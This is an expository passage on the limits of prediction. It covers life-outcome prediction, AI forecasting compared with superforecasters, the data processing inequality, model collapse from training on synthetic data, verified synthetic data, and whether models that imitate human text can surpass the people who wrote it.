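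A low R² is harder to interpret for a rare event. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rates in the training data as 23 per cent for job training, 21 per cent for layoffs and 6 per cent for eviction. Suppose that half of the families have a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other half 10 per cent. Predictions that matched every family's exact risk would have an R² of only 0.03, even though they would identify families at five times the risk of others. Such predictions might be enough to decide whom to offer help, but not to say which families will lose their homes.

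The teams used a variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. This could reflect the limits of the training data they shared, rather than the limits of what can be predicted. In the ten-coin problem, 160 teams given the same ten examples could not reliably identify the subset by any method, because at least 19 examples are necessary. They would all predict badly, although someone who knew the subset would be right 90 per cent of the time. Salganik and colleagues limit their conclusions to six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people.

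### Unpredictable lives or too little data

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error into two parts:

average of (Y − prediction)² = average variance of Y given X + average of (prediction − mean of Y given X)²

This is the squared-error version of the split for log loss. They call the first term on the right "irreducible error" and the second term "learning error", which comes from finite data and imperfect methods.

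To look for the sources of each, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families about the child's life. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's predictions. One boy, Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his actual average was 1.75. He had been attending an online school from the basement that term, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. A girl, Bella, did much worse than expected after her father died. Both events happened after age 9, so the survey could not have recorded them.

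Other causes were present earlier but were missing from the data or only roughly recorded. Lola's relatives and an elderly neighbour had given her a lot of help, which the survey hadn't measured, and her grades averaged 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her grades averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

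These stories make a large irreducible error plausible, but they can't be used to measure it. Explanations are easier to find once the outcome is known, although the researchers reduced this problem by not telling the lead interviewer the child's grades. An event after age 9 adds to irreducible error only to the extent that the earlier data could not have predicted it. A parent's sudden death is hard to predict, but distraction by video games may be easier.

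Learning error was probably large too. Participants had grades for only 2,121 children in the training set. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with just 1,000 of the variables and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters. Adding variables to reduce the irreducible error might increase the learning error unless the study also had more children.

The best R² for grades was 0.19, so irreducible error accounts for at most about 81 per cent of the variance, apart from sampling error. The Challenge gives no lower limit on irreducible error, because with nearly 13,000 variables no two children are likely to have identical records. Irreducible error could also change with different inputs. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, for example, used language models to predict the later outcomes of British people born in 1958 from essays they had written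 as children. The essays predicted cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment.

### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and use simple software. They add that it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities.

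Some uncertainty about elections is plausibly irreducible, given what anyone can know in advance. But the prediction also depends on trained people being close to that limit, and the essay doesn't measure how close they are. People turned out to be far from the limit at predicting the next token of a text, despite a lifetime of reading and writing.

Forecasting scores can't supply the missing measurement. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the exact probability of events that each have a 9 per cent chance scores 0.09 × 0.91 on average, or about 0.08, and no one could do better. A forecaster who gives a 28 per cent chance to events that better-informed people know won't happen also scores about 0.08, but could have scored 0 with their information.

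Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a score is useful only for comparing forecasters, because even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. He nevertheless argues that AI has reached the level of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

AI systems have improved quickly in these comparisons. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions and found that the best ones beat the human crowd but scored significantly worse than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a public comparison of AI and human forecasters, while superforecasters had a score of 0.081.

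The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first AI system to score higher than superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

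The evidence for parity has some weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The differences were not statistically significant, which could mean the forecasters were equally good or there were too few questions to tell them apart. Alexander also notes that on Metaculus, another forecasting site, AI was still far behind professional forecasters in May 2026.

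Some AI systems may also get part of their accuracy from people. On market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is serious.

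*The copier line* (2026) calculates the score of a forecaster who only repeats the price. On ForecastBench's newer scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 50.

| Forecaster, market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying the market price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. None was demonstrably better than the price after correcting for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters each passed an uncorrected test. Their scores suggest that they add some information to the price, but a one-point difference between them is little evidence that either is better.

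These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allowed for parity, but they don't show that irreducible error is the reason for it. Systems that rely on human forecasts could stop improving near the human level even if much better predictions were possible. An AI system that clearly outperformed teams of trained people on new geopolitical questions would show that the people had not been at the limit. Continued parity would be weaker evidence that they had been, because people and AI systems might be missing the same information.

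### What would show a limit

Failed predictions show that the methods people tried, with the data they had, were not good enough. Evidence of a limit has to come from the distribution itself, for example from cases where the same input leads to different outcomes. Suppose a child's average grade is 2 in one term and 3 in the next. A single prediction for both terms, made from data at age 9, has an average squared error of at least 0.25, whatever method produced it. Measuring many children's grades in several terms would therefore give a lower limit on the error of all such predictions.

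Elections and wars do not repeat in this way. Forecasters can group similar events and count how often each outcome occurs, but that frequency does not limit how well someone who can tell the events apart can predict them. If 30 per cent of a group of disputes end in war, each outcome might be a matter of chance, or it might already be clear to someone who has seen the two governments' orders.

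## Whether processing, synthetic data or imitation can add information

A forecaster who hasn't seen two governments' orders can't recover them by computing unless the orders left some trace in the forecaster's data. This is an example of the data processing inequality. People also use the inequality to argue that a model can learn nothing new from synthetic data (training data that a program generates), from playing games against itself, or from its own output. People make a related argument that a model trained to imitate people can't surpass them.

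### What the inequality rules out

Let W stand for some facts about the world, X for data that depend on those facts, and Z for whatever a program produces from X. Write I(W;Z|X) for the information that Z adds about W for someone who already has X. There are two ways to add up the information that X and Z together give about W:

I(W;X,Z) = I(W;X) + I(W;Z|X)

I(W;X,Z) = I(W;Z) + I(W;X|Z)

The program had no access to W except through X. It may have used random numbers, but these had nothing to do with W. So I(W;Z|X) is zero, and

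I(W;Z) = I(W;X) − I(W;X|Z) ≤ I(W;X)

The subtracted term is the information lost in processing, which is never negative. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) give this proof in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* and apply it to models that train on their own output. If each model learns only from what the previous one generated, every round is another stage of processing, so the information about W can't increase.

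In the ten-coin problem, where an unknown subset of the coins determines a noisy label, ten labelled examples carry at most 5.31 of the 10 bits needed to identify the subset. A model trained on them could generate a million more examples, but a learner trained on all of those would still have at most 5.31 bits about the subset. By Fano's inequality, that learner would name the wrong subset at least 37 per cent of the time.

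A program can still raise V-information, despite the inequality, by making the information in X easier to use. In the version with 100 coins, suppose someone with an impossibly large computer found the subset from 332 examples and wrote it on a slip of paper. The slip contains no more information about the subset than the examples do, but a reader who could only guess new labels from the examples can now predict 90 per cent of them correctly.

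The inequality also compares Z with the data, not with what a model has already learned from the data. A model usually misses some information in its training set, and further processing of the same set can recover it. Li and colleagues' limit for each round doesn't cover this case because it assumes the original data are no longer available.

### AlphaZero and the consequences of fixed rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead from the current position and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the result of the game.

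Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that Shannon's measures don't account for limits on computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so someone who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. The training program is also short, and if its random numbers come from a fixed seed, its output is fully determined and the entropy of the finished network is zero. But the network contains megabytes of learned weights, and people have studied its games for new ideas about openings and strategy. A player with limited computing power who knows the rules still lacks what the network learned through thousands of hours of calculation.

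Self-play can't reveal anything that the rules leave open. AlphaZero could play a billion games without learning which opening a particular opponent prefers.

From this, Finzi and colleagues advise using transformations that are hard to reverse to create new content in synthetic data. If a fast, short program can reverse a transformation, the transformation can add very little to the total description of the data, even for an observer with limited time. Being hard to reverse is necessary but far from sufficient, since encryption is also hard to reverse and a learner gains nothing from its output.

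### Models trained on their own output

If a model trains on its own output, the inequality would allow it to stay as good as it was. In practice it gets worse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The loss can come from sampling alone. Suppose each generation of a model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly and then writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. A kind of sentence that makes up one in 1,000 of the original text has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the first batch. If it is absent, no later generation can produce it, and these losses accumulate until, after enough rounds, only one kind of sentence remains.

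Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained the model on the articles and had it generate a continuation for every block of 64 tokens. They then trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on real test text. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original articles, but performance degraded only slightly when they also trained each generation on a random tenth of them. Their method of generating text searched for highly likely continuations, which probably removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have.

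Developers don't usually throw away their old data, though. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. In each round, they either replaced the old data with new synthetic data or added the new data to everything collected so far. The loss on test stories rose round after round when the data was replaced, and stayed level or fell when it accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even if a model wrote it.

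For linear regression, they proved how large the difference is. Let c be the expected error of the first model, which learns from real data only. After n rounds, the expected errors are

replacing the data: c·n

accumulating the data: c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When the data accumulate, the batch from round i is only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise has a weight of 1/i and adds c/i² to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100c if each batch replaces the last, but 1.63c if the batches accumulate, and it then never exceeds 1.645c however many rounds follow.

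Accumulation prevents the collapse, but in this setting adding synthetic data still raises the error to as much as 64 per cent above that from the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also describes models trained on accumulated data as worse than those trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. The fall in the language models' loss is consistent with the inequality, because their training sets grew each round, so later models trained for longer and could learn more of what the original stories contained.

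### Information from outside the loop

The chain from W to X to Z no longer describes the process if something else that depends on W affects the training. Let S be such a signal, for example the result of an experiment. The limit then becomes

I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X) + I(W;S|X)

where the last term is what the signal adds to the data. Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data can improve a model only when this term is above zero.

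One common way to use such a signal is to have a model write several programs for the same task, run tests on them, and train the model on those that pass. The programs differ because the model's output is sampled at random. If the tests are reliable, every program the model trains on is correct, even if only one in five of its attempts succeeds.

If a model's attempts at a problem pass with probability p, a single "pass" or "fail" verdict carries at most h(p) bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.72 bits at one time in five, and about 0.01 bits at one time in 1,000. A model therefore learns little from each attempt at a problem it almost never solves, but these small amounts can add up over many attempts. In the ten-coin problem, a learner with ten examples and a reliable checker for proposed subsets would find the right subset after at most 1,024 attempts.

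Li and colleagues count proof checkers, test runs and human standards as outside signals. An experiment or a person's judgement can provide information that the existing data don't determine. But a proof checker is a fixed program, so someone with its code and unlimited computing power could predict every verdict. For a model that already has the code, the verdicts add no Shannon information about mathematics. They are still useful, as AlphaZero's games are, because they are consequences of known rules that the model hadn't worked out. Li and colleagues' condition is therefore too strict if it refers only to Shannon information.

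A signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. When they trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements, it accepted fewer answers each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the answers had not changed. They report this as an observation from unfinished work, without figures.

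An imperfect verifier can improve a model at first and later limit its progress. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained 40 times on its own pictures. Without a verifier, the pictures degenerated. When a verifier removed the poor ones in each round, the pictures became sharp and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

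Yi and colleagues also analysed linear regression with a verifier that accepts a synthetic example only if it is close enough to the verifier's expectation. Filtering reduces the random error in the model's estimates but also pulls them towards the verifier's beliefs, and in the long run they converge to the centre of those beliefs. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the values the estimates converge to. If the verifier's beliefs are slightly wrong, the early gains level off and can reverse.

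Filtered synthetic data can be better for training a model than human-written data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset did much better than unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. This is possible because human-written data also contain mistakes, and a good check can remove mistakes that would otherwise interfere with training.

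### Learning from people who make mistakes

In a comment on his own essay about language models, Yudkowsky summarizes the argument that AI models trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it, because imitating people never requires an ability that people lack.

In the noisy XOR problem, for example, a model can be more accurate than the labels it trained on. Suppose the labels come from a person who knows the XOR rule but makes a mistake one time in ten. A model that samples its answers from the learned probabilities makes as many mistakes as the person, but one that always picks the more likely label makes none when judged by the true rule.

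This works because the person's mistakes are random. If the person believed that the XOR of two 1s is 1, and labelled them that way every time, the model would copy the mistake.

Several teachers can also make up for one another's ignorance. Suppose ten teachers answer yes-or-no questions. Each knows the answers to a different tenth of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest, so each is right 55 per cent of the time. On any question, one teacher knows the answer and nine guess, so on average 55 per cent of the answers are right. A model trained on enough of these answers to detect the slight majority would be right every time.

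*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves results of this kind and tests them on chess. It also proves that if the teachers contribute equally to the data, a model that draws its answers with the learned probabilities can't beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of theirs. To do better, it has to favour the more probable answers. A language model's temperature setting controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged, and near zero it almost always chooses the most probable answer. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which in noisy XOR raises 0.9 to 0.988.

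The chess test used networks with 50 million parameters, trained on games from Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the text of the games one character at a time, without being given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

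At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player should score about 93 per cent against an opponent rated 450 points lower, so the first network was far stronger than any player in its training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The likely explanation is that weak players make different errors. One player overlooks a threat that most others would see, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. The entropy of the moves fell as the rating limit rose, but they could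 measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. Three datasets are also too few to confirm the explanation.

The result disproves the claim that imitation can never surpass its sources, but it doesn't show how far beyond them imitation can take a model. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Strategies that the data's source never used

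A model may also need abilities that were not used to produce its data. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name at the end of a murder mystery, a reader has to work it out from the clues. The author may never have done this, because an author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

They built two artificial versions of this situation. In one, a program generated a row of 32 random bits and applied four steps of rule 30, a chaotic-looking automaton. The model saw the starting row with its first h bits hidden and had to predict the final row one bit at a time. If three bits are hidden, there are eight possible starting rows. Each bit of the final row can rule out some of them, and once only one is left, the model can calculate the rest of the final row. The total loss should therefore be about three bits.

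The networks' losses settled at about h bits, but the computing power this took grew exponentially with h, as expected if the networks were checking every possible starting row. The researchers inferred this search from the losses and did not find it inside the networks. The program that generated the data had the whole starting row, so it did not need to search.

The second experiment used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. For each sequence, the program generated a new random table of the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. The model was given this table without the probabilities of what follows h of the eight symbols. It could look up the remaining probabilities, but had to estimate the missing ones by counting what had followed those h symbols earlier in the sequence.

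When only part of the table was missing, the final loss matched the best that a combination of the two strategies could achieve. The networks learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate them later, whereas the generating program only looked them up. Estimated epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the model had the whole table or none of it, which fits the idea that the networks had to learn both strategies.

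Both experiments show that training for prediction can produce a strategy that the source of the training data never used. But the strategies were fairly simple, and in the first experiment each additional hidden bit made learning much harder.

### Whether a demanding task is enough

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) applies the same reasoning to internet text. There is probably a list online that gives the product of two large primes and then the primes. A person can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. News stories report events that nobody could have foreseen, and a paper's results section may describe something its authors did not expect. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

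Yudkowsky similarly argues that predicting human errors perfectly is harder than making them, because the predictor would have to know which mistake a person was about to make. He concludes that nothing limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people it predicts, and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being human.

In the factoring example, the product leaves at most one bit of uncertainty about the first prime, because the writer could have put either prime first. A model that can't factor a 2,048-bit product would lose about 1,000 bits on that prime, so learning to factor would greatly reduce its log loss. But a model can't learn to factor such products if no practical method exists, and partial progress towards factoring may not improve its predictions at all. Yudkowsky says in the essay that GPT models won't be able to factor products of large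 primes.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but objected that how hard a task is to do perfectly is weak evidence of what a model will learn from it. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe, which people don't come close to doing. A model with limited computing power has to use it where it lowers the loss most. The easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to copy the reasoning that led to it, and predicting a random slip may be as hopeless as predicting a lottery.

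Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, compared the situation to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. A program that trained on this game and won a third of the time would be unimpressive, because random play does as well. If all three moves are equally likely, the encrypted move contains 1.585 bits of information about the real one, but a program that can't break the encryption can't use any of it.

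Christiano also asked whether a model is more useful when it predicts outcomes directly or when it imitates human reasoning. For example, it can predict the outcome of a news story, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning about that outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some ways, and thought that copying human steps would be more useful for most economically important tasks.

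In the discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that imitation can't produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Kulveit and Christiano agree with him that it can. The chess networks and the experiments with hidden information support this view, but neither shows that training on human text alone would make a model much better than people at most tasks.

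titotal, the physicist who criticized "That Alien Message", doubted that it would do so even in chess. A model trained on every human game would learn to play like the best humans, titotal argued, while Stockfish aims only to win and would crush it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training data named the winner before listing the moves, one could tell a good enough predictor that White wins and have it fill in White's moves. titotal thought this would still be matching patterns in human games. Shlomi's method can pick out the moves most typical of winning, but it works well only if the model can judge positions in which no human has played well.

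Studying current language models can't settle the question, because developers no longer train them only to predict human text. One reviewer of the essay made this point about the models of 2024, which were also trained on synthetic data and human feedback. When such a model surpasses people at a task, the ability may have come from predicting human text, from the additional training, or from both.
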